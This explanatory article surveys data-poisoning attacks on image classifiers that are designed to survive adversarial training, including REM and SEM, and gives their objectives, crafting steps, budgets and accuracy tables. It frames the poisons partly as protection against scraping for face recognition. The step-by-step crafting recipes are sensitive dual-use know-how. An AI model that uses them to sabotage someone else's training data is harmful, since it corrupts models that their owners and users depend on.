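# Data poisons built to survive or subvert adversarial training

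## Adversarial training and the poisons it was thought to remove

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it performs badly. An availability attack is meant to make the model fail on test data in general, whereas a backdoor or targeted attack causes errors only on chosen inputs. In 2019, Ji Feng and colleagues showed that small changes to correctly labelled training images are enough to ruin a deep image classifier. Because the labels stay correct, a person who checks the images one by one finds nothing to fix. Researchers also call this kind of availability attack a delusive attack.

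Some of this research concerns sabotage, but much of it is meant as protection. A person who posts photographs online, or a company that hosts them, may want to make them useless to anyone who scrapes them to train a face recognition system. The technical literature calls the owner of the pictures the "attacker" and the scraper the "victim", the same terms it uses for sabotage.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) argued in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that the victim should use adversarial training, which others had developed to protect finished models from manipulated inputs. This defence seemed to work against all such poisons, restoring most of the lost accuracy in every case the team tried. Other researchers have since designed poisons to defeat it. Some keep an adversarially trained model from becoming accurate, and others leave it accurate but remove the robustness that adversarial training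 is meant to provide.

### Standard and adversarial training

An image classifier is a function f with adjustable parameters θ. For an image x with correct label y, the loss L(f(x; θ), y) is a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from y. Standard training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

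A classifier trained this way can be highly accurate and still fail when someone changes a test image by an amount too small to see. The altered image is an adversarial example. Adversarial training is the usual remedy. In the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018, the classifier trains on the worst version of each image within a fixed radius ε:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

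The inner maximization searches for the perturbation δᵢ that does the most damage to the current model, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to withstand it. The worst perturbation depends on the parameters, so the search must start over at every training step. A larger radius usually gives a more robust model, as *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) notes, but it also makes training harder. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that adversarial training still had trouble converging at a radius of 16/255, even on small images.

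Most of the experiments measure perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. An image file stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and training software divides them by 255. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets each colour value rise or fall by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. All 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 pixel colour image may change at once. Huang and colleagues, following earlier work, treat changes of this size as imperceptible. A few experiments instead use the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

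The poison budget is the largest change the poisoner may make to a training image. The training budget is the same kind of limit, the radius the victim uses in adversarial training. The poisoner fixes the poison budget when releasing the data, and the victim later chooses the training budget independently.

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a point inside the allowed ball and computes how the loss changes with each colour value. It then moves every value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the ball if needed, and repeats. Tao and colleagues used seven steps, each a fifth of the radius long. Several poisons depend on running PGD with the sign reversed, which finds a perturbation that lowers the loss.

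Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on test images that an attack has perturbed within a stated radius. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 images in ten classes, Tao and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 94.62% for a ResNet-18 after standard training and 85.18% after adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, both on unpoisoned data. The loss is worse on larger problems. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. If a poisoned model reaches 85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, almost all of the roughly ten-point loss therefore comes from the adversarial training rather than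 the poison.

### Robust and non-robust features

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave an influential explanation of why tiny perturbations affect a network so much and a person so little. Images contain patterns, called non-robust features, that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. A robust feature still predicts the label after any perturbation within the stated radius. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so an ordinary classifier uses both kinds.

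The evidence for this view came from deliberately mislabelled data. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images so that a standard model misclassified them, taking a dog for a cat, for example, and then trained new models on those images with the wrong labels. The new models did surprisingly well on ordinary images. If the perturbations had been meaningless noise, the models should have learned nothing about cats from pictures of dogs labelled "cat", so the perturbations must have carried usable information about cats that people do not notice.

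Whether a pattern counts as robust depends on the radius, which is the largest perturbation allowed. A pattern that survives a change of 2/255 may not survive one of 8/255. Much of the later trouble for the defence comes from this dependence.

### Three early poisons

Huang and colleagues designed error-minimizing noise to make images "unlearnable". Their idea was that a model learns most from examples on which its loss is high, so an example whose loss is already near zero contributes little. The noise comes from a min-min problem, in which both the parameters and the perturbation work to reduce the same loss:

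min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ min over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

In practice, the poisoner alternates between training a source model and updating the noise. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues trained the model for ten steps, updated the noise on every image with 20 steps of loss-lowering PGD, and repeated the cycle until the model's error on the noisy images fell below 1%. They also made a class-wise version, in which all images of a class share one noise pattern. With the entire training set poisoned at a budget of 8/255, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from about 95% to 19.93% with separate noise for each image and to 16.42% with class-wise noise, compared with 10% for random guessing.

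Fowl and colleagues instead raised the loss. They used a crafting model, a network already trained on clean data, and kept its parameters fixed while running 250 steps of PGD on each training image to make the model misclassify it. They then released the perturbed images with their original, correct labels. A variant steers every image of one class towards the same wrong class. Huang and colleagues had earlier tried loss-raising noise on individual images, with 20 steps of PGD, and found that networks still learned perfectly well. The stronger version by Fowl and colleagues cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. On ImageNet, the class-targeted variant cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%.

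The neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA), by Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, takes on the poisoner's problem more directly. The poisoner would like to choose perturbations that maximize the validation loss of the model the victim ends up with. But that model is itself the result of training on the perturbed images, so every small adjustment of the poison would in principle mean following its effect through a whole training run. Yuan and Wu avoided this with a result about infinitely wide networks. The average prediction of such networks after training for a time t has a closed formula:

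prediction on V = K(V,T) · K(T,T)⁻¹ · (I − exp(−λt K(T,T))) · Y

V stands for the validation images, T for the poisoned training images, Y for the training labels and λ for the learning rate. K is the neural tangent kernel, which gives a similarity score for each pair of images. The poisoner can differentiate this formula with respect to the perturbations and raise the validation loss by gradient ascent, without training a network. Because the formula describes a family of networks rather than one with particular weights, the poison also works on models the poisoner has never seen. At a budget of 8/255, the best version reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.92% to 33.29%. Yuan and Wu report a computing time of five hours, compared with five to seven days for the earlier method of Feng and colleagues.

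All three poisons succeed against standard training because it fits whatever predicts the label in the images it is given. In the crudest attack they tried, Tao and colleagues drew one random pattern for each class and added it, unoptimized, to every image of that class. At 8/255, this reduced the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 to 10.12%, even though the cats and lorries were still in the images. Tao and colleagues connect this with the known tendency of gradient-trained networks to learn a simple pattern and neglect others that are just as predictive. Optimized noise seems to offer a similar shortcut. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reports that images perturbed by NTGA and several related methods are linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum is enough to sort them by class. Test images lack the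 pattern, so what the network has learned doesn't help it classify them.

Adversarial poisoning instead teaches the victim network real features under the wrong labels, as experiments by Fowl and colleagues show. Their victim network fitted 99.99% of the poisoned images but classified only 6.16% of the clean versions correctly. When they had perturbed dogs towards "cat", the network later classified clean cats as dogs. Retraining on the labels that the crafting model assigned to the perturbed images raised clean accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. The victim cannot do this because it requires the crafting model, and a victim with the clean data to train one would not need the poisoned images.

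### The case for adversarial training as a general answer

Tao and colleagues claimed that adversarial training is a principled defence against delusive attacks, whatever method produced the perturbations. They tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, limiting both the poisons and the adversarial training perturbations to 8/255. Standard training on the poisoned sets gave clean accuracies between 9.40% and 61.35%. Adversarial training gave between 82.84% and 86.74% on the same sets, compared with 85.18% when the training data was clean. Adding random noise of the same size during training barely helped, so the improvement came from training on worst-case perturbations.

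The poison designers found much the same thing. Huang and colleagues recovered about 85% accuracy on their own unlearnable images with adversarial training. Fowl and colleagues got 83.01% with it, and listed this among the limitations of their method. None of the other defences they tried passed 25%, including smoothing, mixing images together and adding noise to the gradients. Hapuarachchi and Xiong found the same for NTGA in their own experiments.

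Fu and colleagues give the most detailed comparison. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with each of the three methods at 8/255, using the class-targeted form of adversarial poisoning, and trained a ResNet-18 at several training budgets. The entries are clean accuracies in per cent.

| Training budget | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poisoning | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 16.27 |
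| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 41.53 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 85.13 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 89.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 88.96 |

At half the poison budget the damage is practically gone. Against adversarial poisoning, an eighth is enough.

Tao and colleagues offered two explanations for why the defence should work. The first is that adversarial training keeps the model from leaning on non-robust features, which are the ones a small perturbation can tamper with. They worked this out in a toy model. A label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has mean y, and d weak features have mean ηy each, with η no larger than 1/3. All of them carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A poisoner with a budget of 2η can flip the weak features, moving their mean from ηy to −ηy, but cannot flip the strong one. The best standard classifier weights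 each feature by its mean, so after the flip it counts every weak feature the wrong way round. Its accuracy on clean data becomes

Φ( (1 − dη²) / (σ√(1 + dη²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and 5,000 weak features, that is about 66%, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on clean data.

If the victim trains adversarially with the same budget of 2η, the worst-case perturbation makes each flipped feature count against the correct label, whatever the sign of its weight. The appendix to *Better Safe Than Sorry* proves that the best linear classifier therefore gives those features zero weight and uses only the strong feature. Its clean accuracy is Φ(1/σ), or 84% in the example, regardless of the number of weak features.

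The poisoner can also push the weak features the other way, from ηy to 3ηy, so that they agree with the label too strongly. Standard training then relies on them too much and reaches about 86% accuracy. Adversarial training subtracts 2η from the inflated mean, which restores the original η and returns accuracy to 89%. Here the model still uses non-robust features, though in moderation, so saying that adversarial training ignores them slightly overstates the mechanism. Their continued use does not harm clean accuracy, but stability attacks, which target robust accuracy, later exploited this same direction of perturbation.

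The second explanation is a containment argument, and it needs no assumption about features. Let x be a clean image and x̂ its poisoned version. If the poison budget is ε, the two are at most ε apart. Distance is symmetric, so x also lies within ε of x̂. Adversarial training on x̂ with a training budget of at least ε searches a ball that contains the clean image, and the largest loss in that ball cannot be smaller than the loss at x:

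L(f(x; θ), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x̂ + δ; θ), y)

Tao and colleagues state, for whole distributions, that a classifier's average loss on clean data is never greater than its average adversarial loss on the poisoned data. This holds for any classifier and any poison within the training budget. If the training budget is smaller than the poison budget, the clean image may fall outside the ball that adversarial training searches around the poisoned image, and the bound is no longer guaranteed. If the training budget is much larger, the bound still holds but may be loose.

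Tao and colleagues also illustrated why the ball has to cover the poison. They used a two-class data set made by Harshay Shah and colleagues, in which each picture shows a handwritten digit above a photograph and either half predicts the class. Networks use the easy digit and disregard the photograph, much as they do with a poison. Shah and colleagues had tried adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, but a VGG-16 network trained that way scored 51.6%, close to chance, when the digits were random at test time. Tao and colleagues let the search change the digit completely while leaving the photograph alone, and the same architecture scored 91.2%. This worked because they knew which part of the picture to distrust, which the victim of a real poisoning attack seldom knows.

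### What the containment argument leaves open

The table above shows that containment cannot be the whole explanation. With a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255, the inequality guarantees nothing, yet accuracy recovers almost entirely. Huang and colleagues raised the noise to 24/255 while keeping the training budget at 8/255, and clean accuracy still reached 79%. The recovery in these cases must come from some property of the early poisons, most plausibly their reliance on brittle patterns that even a modest worst-case search destroys. It would be risky to assume that the next poison will be as brittle, since Huang and colleagues suggested building the noise from robust features instead.

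Where the inequality does apply, it is only an upper bound. It limits clean error if training reaches a low adversarial loss on the poisoned data, but it does not guarantee that training will do so. A useless classifier also satisfies it, with a high loss on both sides. Even when the adversarial loss is low, the bound covers only the clean versions of the training images, and performance on new test images depends on generalization, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge.

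If the poisoner and the victim have equal budgets, the trained model can therefore have poor accuracy on the clean training images only if its adversarial loss on the poisoned ones stays high. A poisoner with a larger budget can instead try to make the adversarial loss low while keeping clean accuracy poor, which is the approach behind robust error-minimizing noise.

Covering the clean image during training does not guarantee robust accuracy. The ball around a poisoned image contains the clean image, but not necessarily every image close to the clean one. A model may therefore classify the clean image correctly but fail on a slightly perturbed copy that training never covered. To cover those copies too, the victim may need up to twice the budget.

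An attacker can therefore aim to lower either clean accuracy or robust accuracy. Every poison described so far lowers clean accuracy, which suits someone who wants to make scraped data worthless. Lowering robust accuracy suits someone who expects to attack the finished model at test time. It may also be harder to notice, because the model still does well on ordinary test images. The victim would lose the robustness that was the reason for accepting the extra computation and the ten-point drop in clean accuracy.

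Tao and colleagues concentrated on clean accuracy, but they observed on a data set of house numbers that delusive attacks varied in their effect on robust accuracy, and they recommended further study. Even NTGA, one of the early poisons, is known to reduce robustness slightly under adversarial training, according to Hapuarachchi and Xiong.

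## Robust error-minimizing noise

Huang and colleagues chose their error-minimizing noise to make the loss low at the poisoned image, without controlling the loss at neighbouring images, which are the ones a network trains on in adversarial training. Fu and colleagues attributed the noise's failure to this gap. They plotted the training loss of networks trained on clean and on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The noise kept the loss low in standard training but did so less well in adversarial training. As the training budget grew, the loss curve for the poisoned images rose until it coincided with the curve for clean ones.

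Fu and colleagues interpreted this using the intuition behind the original noise, that a high loss means the network still has something to learn from an example. The inner maximization of adversarial training raises the loss that the noise had suppressed, so the network keeps learning from the content of the image. This reading of the curves is plausible but unproven, and they leave a theoretical account to future work. A poison can also ruin training without a low loss on the crafting model, since adversarial poisoning raises that loss and works too. In both cases, the victim network fits the poisoned images in a way that causes errors on test images. To do the same damage under adversarial training, a poison has to offer a way of fitting the images that still works after a worst-case perturbation.

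Robust error-minimizing noise (REM) is an attempt to build a poison that survives adversarial training. The poisoner looks for noise that keeps the loss low at the poisoned image and everywhere within a chosen distance of it.

### The min-min-max objective

Fu and colleagues added a third level to the min-min problem of Huang and colleagues:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ min over ‖pᵢ‖ ≤ ρᵤ of ( max over ‖aᵢ‖ ≤ ρₐ of L(f(xᵢ + pᵢ + aᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ) ]

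The perturbation pᵢ is the poison, which the poisoner publishes as part of image i. The perturbation aᵢ is a simulated attack, which the poisoner does not publish. The poison budget is ρᵤ, and the simulated training budget is ρₐ, the radius the poisoner expects the victim to use in adversarial training.

The innermost maximization simulates the search that the victim will run during adversarial training. With the poison and the current network fixed, it searches for the nearby image with the highest loss. The middle minimization adjusts the poison to make this highest loss as low as possible. The outer minimization fits the parameters θ of the crafting model, which stands in for the victim's network, to the resulting images.

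In the two inner levels, the poison is chosen first and the simulated attack second, so the attack can be tailored to the poison. This matches reality, where the poisoner releases the images once and can't change them when the victim starts training. If the order were reversed, the poison could be tailored to each attack and would look much stronger than it was.

If the poisoner raises a colour value from 100 to 108, a victim who trains at a radius of 4/255 can lower it only to 104, so at least half of the change survives. Ordinary error-minimizing noise needs to produce a low loss only at 108, and the loss at 104 may be high. REM must keep the loss low over the whole range from 104 to 112, for all 3,072 colour values of the image at once.

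A victim who trains at a radius of 8/255 can bring the value all the way back to 100, and the original image with it. For this reason the poison budget has to be larger than the simulated training budget. If ρᵤ ≤ ρₐ, the simulated attack may always choose a = −p, which cancels the poison exactly, so

min over ‖p‖ ≤ ρᵤ of ( max over ‖a‖ ≤ ρₐ of L(f(x + p + a; θ), y) ) ≥ L(f(x; θ), y)

No poison can then push the worst-case loss below the loss on the clean image. This is the containment argument from the poisoner's side. A larger poison budget removes this limit, but it doesn't guarantee that a good poison exists or that gradient descent will find it.

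### The algorithm

The poisoner can't solve any of the three levels exactly and approximates them in turn. For a poison budget of 8/255 and a simulated training budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the code that Fu and colleagues released uses a ResNet-18 as the crafting model and trains it for 5,000 updates. Each update uses a batch of 128 images and goes through these steps:

1. Start from a random perturbation p within the poison budget.
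2. Draw a random transformation t, such as a mirror flip or a slightly shifted crop, and apply it to the poisoned images x + p.
3. Run ten steps of loss-raising PGD, each 0.8/255 long, to find an adversarial perturbation a for the transformed images.
4. Hold a fixed and compute the gradient, with respect to p, of the loss at t(x + p) + a.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for five transformations in all and average the five gradients. Move every value of p by 1.6/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, then clip it to the poison budget.
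6. Go through steps 2 to 5 ten times.
7. Draw one more transformation, find a new adversarial perturbation for the finished poison, and update the parameters of the crafting model to lower the loss on the resulting images.

After training the crafting model, the poisoner freezes it and uses it to compute the final poison p for each image x, again by gradient descent on the averaged worst-case loss. The published image is x + p, without the transformations and adversarial perturbations, which were used only to compute p.

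Step 4 contains the main approximation. To improve the poison, one needs to know how the maximum loss over all allowed attacks changes with p. This maximum has no formula that software could differentiate, so Fu and colleagues find the attack first and then treat it as a constant, as though a small change in the poison would not change the worst attack. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same approximation when it updates the network's parameters.

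Step 7 is adversarial training of the crafting model on the poisoned images, and REM does not work without it. *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that when the crafting model instead trained on the poisoned images with no adversarial perturbation added, a victim who trained at 4/255 recovered a clean accuracy of 88.70%, nearly the same as with ordinary noise. The same paper claims that the released code departs from the published objective by including this step. That criticism seems mistaken. The published algorithm includes the step, and the objective calls for it because the outer minimization lowers the loss after the simulated attack.

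The crafting model trains for only 5,000 updates, or about 13 passes over the 50,000 training images, compared with about 100 passes for the victim networks in the same experiments. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, place REM among the poisons made with slightly trained crafting models, whose perturbations tend to be broad patches of colour rather than fine texture. They suggest this is because networks learn coarse patterns before fine ones.

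### Averaging over transformations

Steps 2 and 5 carry out a technique called expectation over transformation. Anish Athalye and colleagues had developed it to make adversarial examples that keep working after someone transforms the image. Applied to the poison, it changes the inner problem for each image to

min over ‖p‖ ≤ ρᵤ of E over t of [ max over ‖a‖ ≤ ρₐ of L(f(t(x + p) + a; θ), y) ]

where E stands for the average over random transformations. The transformation comes before the attack because a victim's training usually runs in that order. The software first flips and crops the image at random, a routine measure against overfitting known as data augmentation, and then searches for the worst perturbation of what is left.

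Fu and colleagues added the averaging because their first version, which lacked it, failed. At the budgets used above, the victim's clean accuracy after adversarial training at 4/255 was 48.16% with averaging and 89.41% without, compared with 89.51% after training on clean data. At 2/255, it was 30.69% with averaging and 91.76% without, so the unaveraged noise was weaker than ordinary error-minimizing noise, which leaves accuracy at 71.43%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images in 100 classes, leaving out the averaging raised accuracy at 4/255 from 27.10% to 63.79%.

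Flipping and cropping alone do not defeat the noise made without averaging. In standard training, where the victims also used both transformations, this noise cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 18.55%, compared with 27.09% for the noise made with averaging. The unaveraged noise fails only when the victim combines transformations with adversarial training. Fu and colleagues do not explain why.

Averaging over transformations also fails without the simulated attack, so the poison needs both. With a simulated training budget of zero, the innermost maximization disappears and the method reduces to ordinary error-minimizing noise with averaging. A victim who trained at 4/255 on the result reached 89.15% accuracy.

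### Clean accuracy after adversarial training

In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues poisoned the whole training set and trained a new ResNet-18 on it adversarially, using ten PGD steps for each update. They then measured the model's accuracy on unmodified test images but not its robust accuracy, so their results cannot show whether a poisoned model still resists attacks. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, point out the same omission in the papers on several earlier poisons.

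The table shows clean accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for a poison budget of 8/255. The last five columns show results for REM made with different simulated training budgets, one per column.

| Training budget | Clean data | REM, 0 | REM, 1/255 | REM, 2/255 | REM, 3/255 | REM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.66 | 15.18 | 13.05 | 20.60 | 20.67 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 27.20 | 14.28 | 22.60 | 25.11 | 28.21 |
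| 2/255 | 92.37 | 75.42 | 29.78 | 25.41 | 27.29 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 88.08 | 73.08 | 46.18 | 30.85 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 89.15 | 86.34 | 75.14 | 47.51 | 48.16 |

REM works well as long as the victim trains at or below the radius the poisoner simulated, but it weakens quickly beyond that. Noise made for 1/255 holds accuracy to 14.28% when the victim trains at that radius, but accuracy rises to 29.78% at 2/255 and 73.08% at 3/255. Noise made for 2/255 weakens similarly, with accuracy reaching 46.18% when the victim trains at 3/255 and 75.14% at 4/255.

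Noise built to withstand stronger adversarial training is somewhat less effective against standard training. Noise made for adversarial training at 4/255 leaves a model with 27.09% accuracy after standard training, about twice what ordinary error-minimizing noise leaves. A data owner who expects scrapers to use standard training would therefore do better with ordinary noise.

Fu and colleagues recommend setting the simulated training budget to half the poison budget, because this gave the most consistent protection over a range of training budgets. Their results support this as a rough guide. On CIFAR-10, noise made for 3/255 did slightly better than noise made for 4/255, the half setting, in every row of the table. On CIFAR-100, the half setting was clearly better against the strongest victim, with 27.10% at a training budget of 4/255 compared with 41.43% for noise made for 3/255. The argument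 for a larger poison budget also favors a middle value, because a small simulated budget leaves the poison unprepared for adversarial training, and one close to the poison budget lets the simulated attack undo nearly all of the poison's effect.

### Larger budgets and other data sets

A training budget of 4/255 is modest, since much of the research on adversarial training uses 8/255. To simulate 8/255 at the recommended ratio, the poisoner needs a poison budget of 16/255, about 6% of the colour range. Fu and colleagues ran both settings on three data sets, including a subset of ImageNet made up of its first 100 classes. The entries are again clean accuracies in per cent, and the simulated training budget equals the victim's in every row.

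| Data set | Poison budget | Training budget | Clean data | Ordinary noise | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 48.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 8/255 | 84.79 | 64.71 | 36.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 64.50 | 63.43 | 27.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 8/255 | 58.27 | 56.66 | 23.29 |
| ImageNet subset | 8/255 | 4/255 | 66.62 | 63.40 | 41.66 |
| ImageNet subset | 16/255 | 8/255 | 53.12 | 46.44 | 26.64 |

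REM reduces accuracy by 25 to 48 points, while ordinary noise usually reduces it by only a few. However, the images do not become strictly unlearnable. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets, so the victim's network still learns a good deal that applies to the test images, though probably not enough to make scraping the data worthwhile.

Ordinary noise lowers the victim's accuracy by one point in the first CIFAR-10 row and by 20 in the second, although the poison budget is twice the training budget in both. The ratio of the budgets therefore cannot fully explain the difference, and the absolute size of the noise seems to matter too. Of the 48 points that REM removes in the second row, ordinary noise of the same size would remove about 20. On CIFAR-100, ordinary noise has almost no effect in either setting.

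The ratio of poison budget to training budget does matter when the size of the noise stays the same. With a poison budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, ordinary error-minimizing noise left test accuracy at 64.71% against a training budget of 8/255, 41.95% against 4/255 and 22.46% against 2/255. At 4/255, the neural tangent attack (NTGA) left 32.80%, not far above the 23.52% to 28.31% for REM noise made with simulated budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. A poisoner whose budget is four times the victim's can thus do serious damage to CIFAR-10 with a method that makes no allowance for adversarial training. On the ImageNet subset, the gap was still wide at the same budgets, with 41.08% for NTGA and 11.20% for the best REM noise.

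The figures for large ordinary noise warrant some caution. Huang and colleagues used still larger noise at the same training budget of 8/255 and measured 79%, well above Fu and colleagues' 64.71%. Fu and colleagues made their own version of the noise, so the gap may come from differences in how the two teams generated it or trained the victim model.

REM also keeps some of its effect when the victim measures perturbations in a different norm from the one the poisoner simulated. Fu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 16/255. After adversarial training within an ℓ2 radius of 100/255, accuracy was 62.76% with REM, 82.55% with ordinary noise and 89.91% with clean data. In the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, training at a radius of 3000/255 gave 55.98% with REM and 69.82% with ordinary noise. At the smaller radius of 1000/255, ordinary noise did more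 damage than REM, leaving accuracy at 18.49%, compared with 29.07% for REM.

### Repeat measurements and stronger victims

The figure of 48.16% comes from a single random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a run. *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* reports 42.31%, 47.42% and 48.16% for three seeds at the same budgets. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports 46.72% in its own comparison. The damage is therefore real and, if anything, slightly greater than first reported. Because results vary by about six points between seeds, the small advantage of the 3/255 noise on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance.

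Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, retested REM at a poison budget of 8/255, using larger training budgets than Fu and colleagues had tried for noise of that size. With a training budget of 2/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached 30.64% accuracy, and at 4/255 it reached 39.45%. At 6/255 it recovered to 81.91%, compared with 87.54% on clean data. At 8/255 the poison no longer had any effect, and the model scored 85.99%, slightly above the 85.10% for clean data. Zhu and colleagues conclude that REM works only if the training budget is less than half the poison budget, but in their results it still does great damage at exactly half and fails somewhere between half and three quarters.

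REM thus leaves the containment argument intact. *Better Safe Than Sorry* had argued for a training budget at least as large as the poison budget, and REM achieves nothing against a victim who follows that advice. It does disprove the more reassuring impression left by the early experiments, that half the poison budget or less is enough. A victim who doesn't know the poison budget has to guess high, which lowers clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that training at 8/255 reduced clean accuracy by more than nine points even on unpoisoned data, about twice the reduction from training at 4/255.

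### Computing cost

Making REM noise for CIFAR-10 took Fu and colleagues 22.6 hours on one V100 graphics processor. Ordinary error-minimizing noise took 0.4 hours, targeted adversarial poisoning 0.5 and NTGA 5.2. For the ImageNet subset, REM took 51.2 hours on four V100s, and ordinary error-minimizing noise took 3.9.

The nested loops account for most of the difference in running time. On CIFAR-10, each of the ten steps that improve the poison uses five adversarial perturbations. Each perturbation takes ten gradient computations to find, and one more gives the gradient for the poison. That makes 550 computations, and updating the crafting model adds another 11, for a total of 561. Ordinary noise takes ten steps and one update, or 11 computations. The ratio of 51 is close to the measured ratio of running times, about 56.

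The poisoner also needs more computation than the victim. Adversarial training in these experiments took 40,000 updates of 11 gradient computations each, or 440,000 in all, while preparing the crafting model took about 2.8 million. A company that wants to protect a fixed collection only has to do this once, but the computation required would grow quickly for larger images and collections. Fu and colleagues named a method that needs less computation as a goal for later research.

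## Later error-minimizing noises and why they survive

REM simulates the victim's attack both when searching for the noise, which takes most of the computation, and when training the crafting model. Liu and colleagues tested which of the two makes the noise robust and found that simulating the attack during the noise search does more harm than good.

### The crafting model or the noise

They made several versions of the noise for CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each with a training budget of 4/255. The same training on clean data gives 89.51% accuracy. The first row of the table is REM.

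| Perturbation in the noise search | Perturbation in training the crafting model | Hours to make the noise | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 22 | 46.72 |
| Adversarial | None | 15 | 88.28 |
| None | Adversarial | 6 | 37.90 |
| Random | Adversarial | 6 | 30.26 |

The poison lowers the victim's accuracy by about one point if the crafting model trains without attacks, but does more damage than REM if only the noise search omits them. This is probably because an adversarially trained crafting model makes little use of patterns that a perturbation of 4/255 can erase. The noise has to contain something that survives such a perturbation to lower the model's loss, even when the search includes no attacks.

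The last row is stable error-minimizing noise (SEM), the method that Liu and colleagues propose. The crafting model trains as in REM, but the noise for each image solves

min over ‖p‖ ≤ ρᵤ of E over t and r of L(f(t(x + p) + r; θ), y)

where t is a random transformation and r shifts every colour value by a random amount between −ρₐ and ρₐ. SEM therefore lowers the average loss around the poisoned image, and REM the highest loss. Because a random shift costs almost nothing to draw, SEM made the noise for CIFAR-10 in 5.78 hours, 3.91 times as fast as REM.

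Preparing the noise for the worst case surprisingly weakens it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the noise overfits to the simulated attacks because they are too similar to one another. The noise and the attack keep adjusting to each other during crafting, whereas a victim attacks fixed noise with a network that changes throughout training. In a two-dimensional projection, REM's simulated attacks covered a narrow region and resembled the victim's attacks less closely than random perturbations did.

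In another experiment, they replaced the PGD attack inside REM with other methods, keeping the budgets at 8/255 and 4/255. A crude one-step attack improved the poison, lowering the victim's accuracy from 48.16% to 40.95%. A stronger version of PGD that tunes its own step size weakened the poison, raising accuracy to 80.87%, not far below the 89.51% for clean data. Solving REM's inner maximization better thus made the poison much worse, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that REM works because it solves its min-min-max problem well.

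Liu and colleagues also report two correlations, which are weaker evidence. They saved the crafting model and the noise at several points during a REM run and measured the robustness of each. The crafting model's robustness correlated with the damage to the victim at 0.96, and the noise's robustness at −0.59. But the model and the poison both change during the run, so a high correlation may not reflect causation. The pseudocode also swaps the main text's definitions of the two measures, so it is unclear which correlation belongs to which measure. The ablation in the table doesn't depend on either measure.

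### Taking the attack out of the noise search

In *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Bin Fang and colleagues remove the perturbation from the noise search altogether. They call their objective min-max-min, in contrast to REM's min-min-max, and solve it in two stages:

pᵢ = the p with ‖p‖ ≤ ρᵤ that minimizes L(f(xᵢ + p; θ), yᵢ)

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max over ‖aᵢ‖ ≤ ρₐ of L(f(xᵢ + pᵢ + aᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + (1/K) Σₖ (fₖ(xᵢ; θ) − 1/K)² ]

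The algorithm first finds the noise, then finds the attack on the noisy image, and then updates the crafting model, although the name could suggest that the noise responds to the attack. The difference from REM is that the noise has to lower the loss only at the poisoned image itself, and the robustness has to come from the crafting model alone. This is close to the third row of the table above.

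Fang and colleagues justify the new order by saying that REM's crafting model is not robust, but they overlook that this model is adversarially trained. The ablation results are a better reason for the change.

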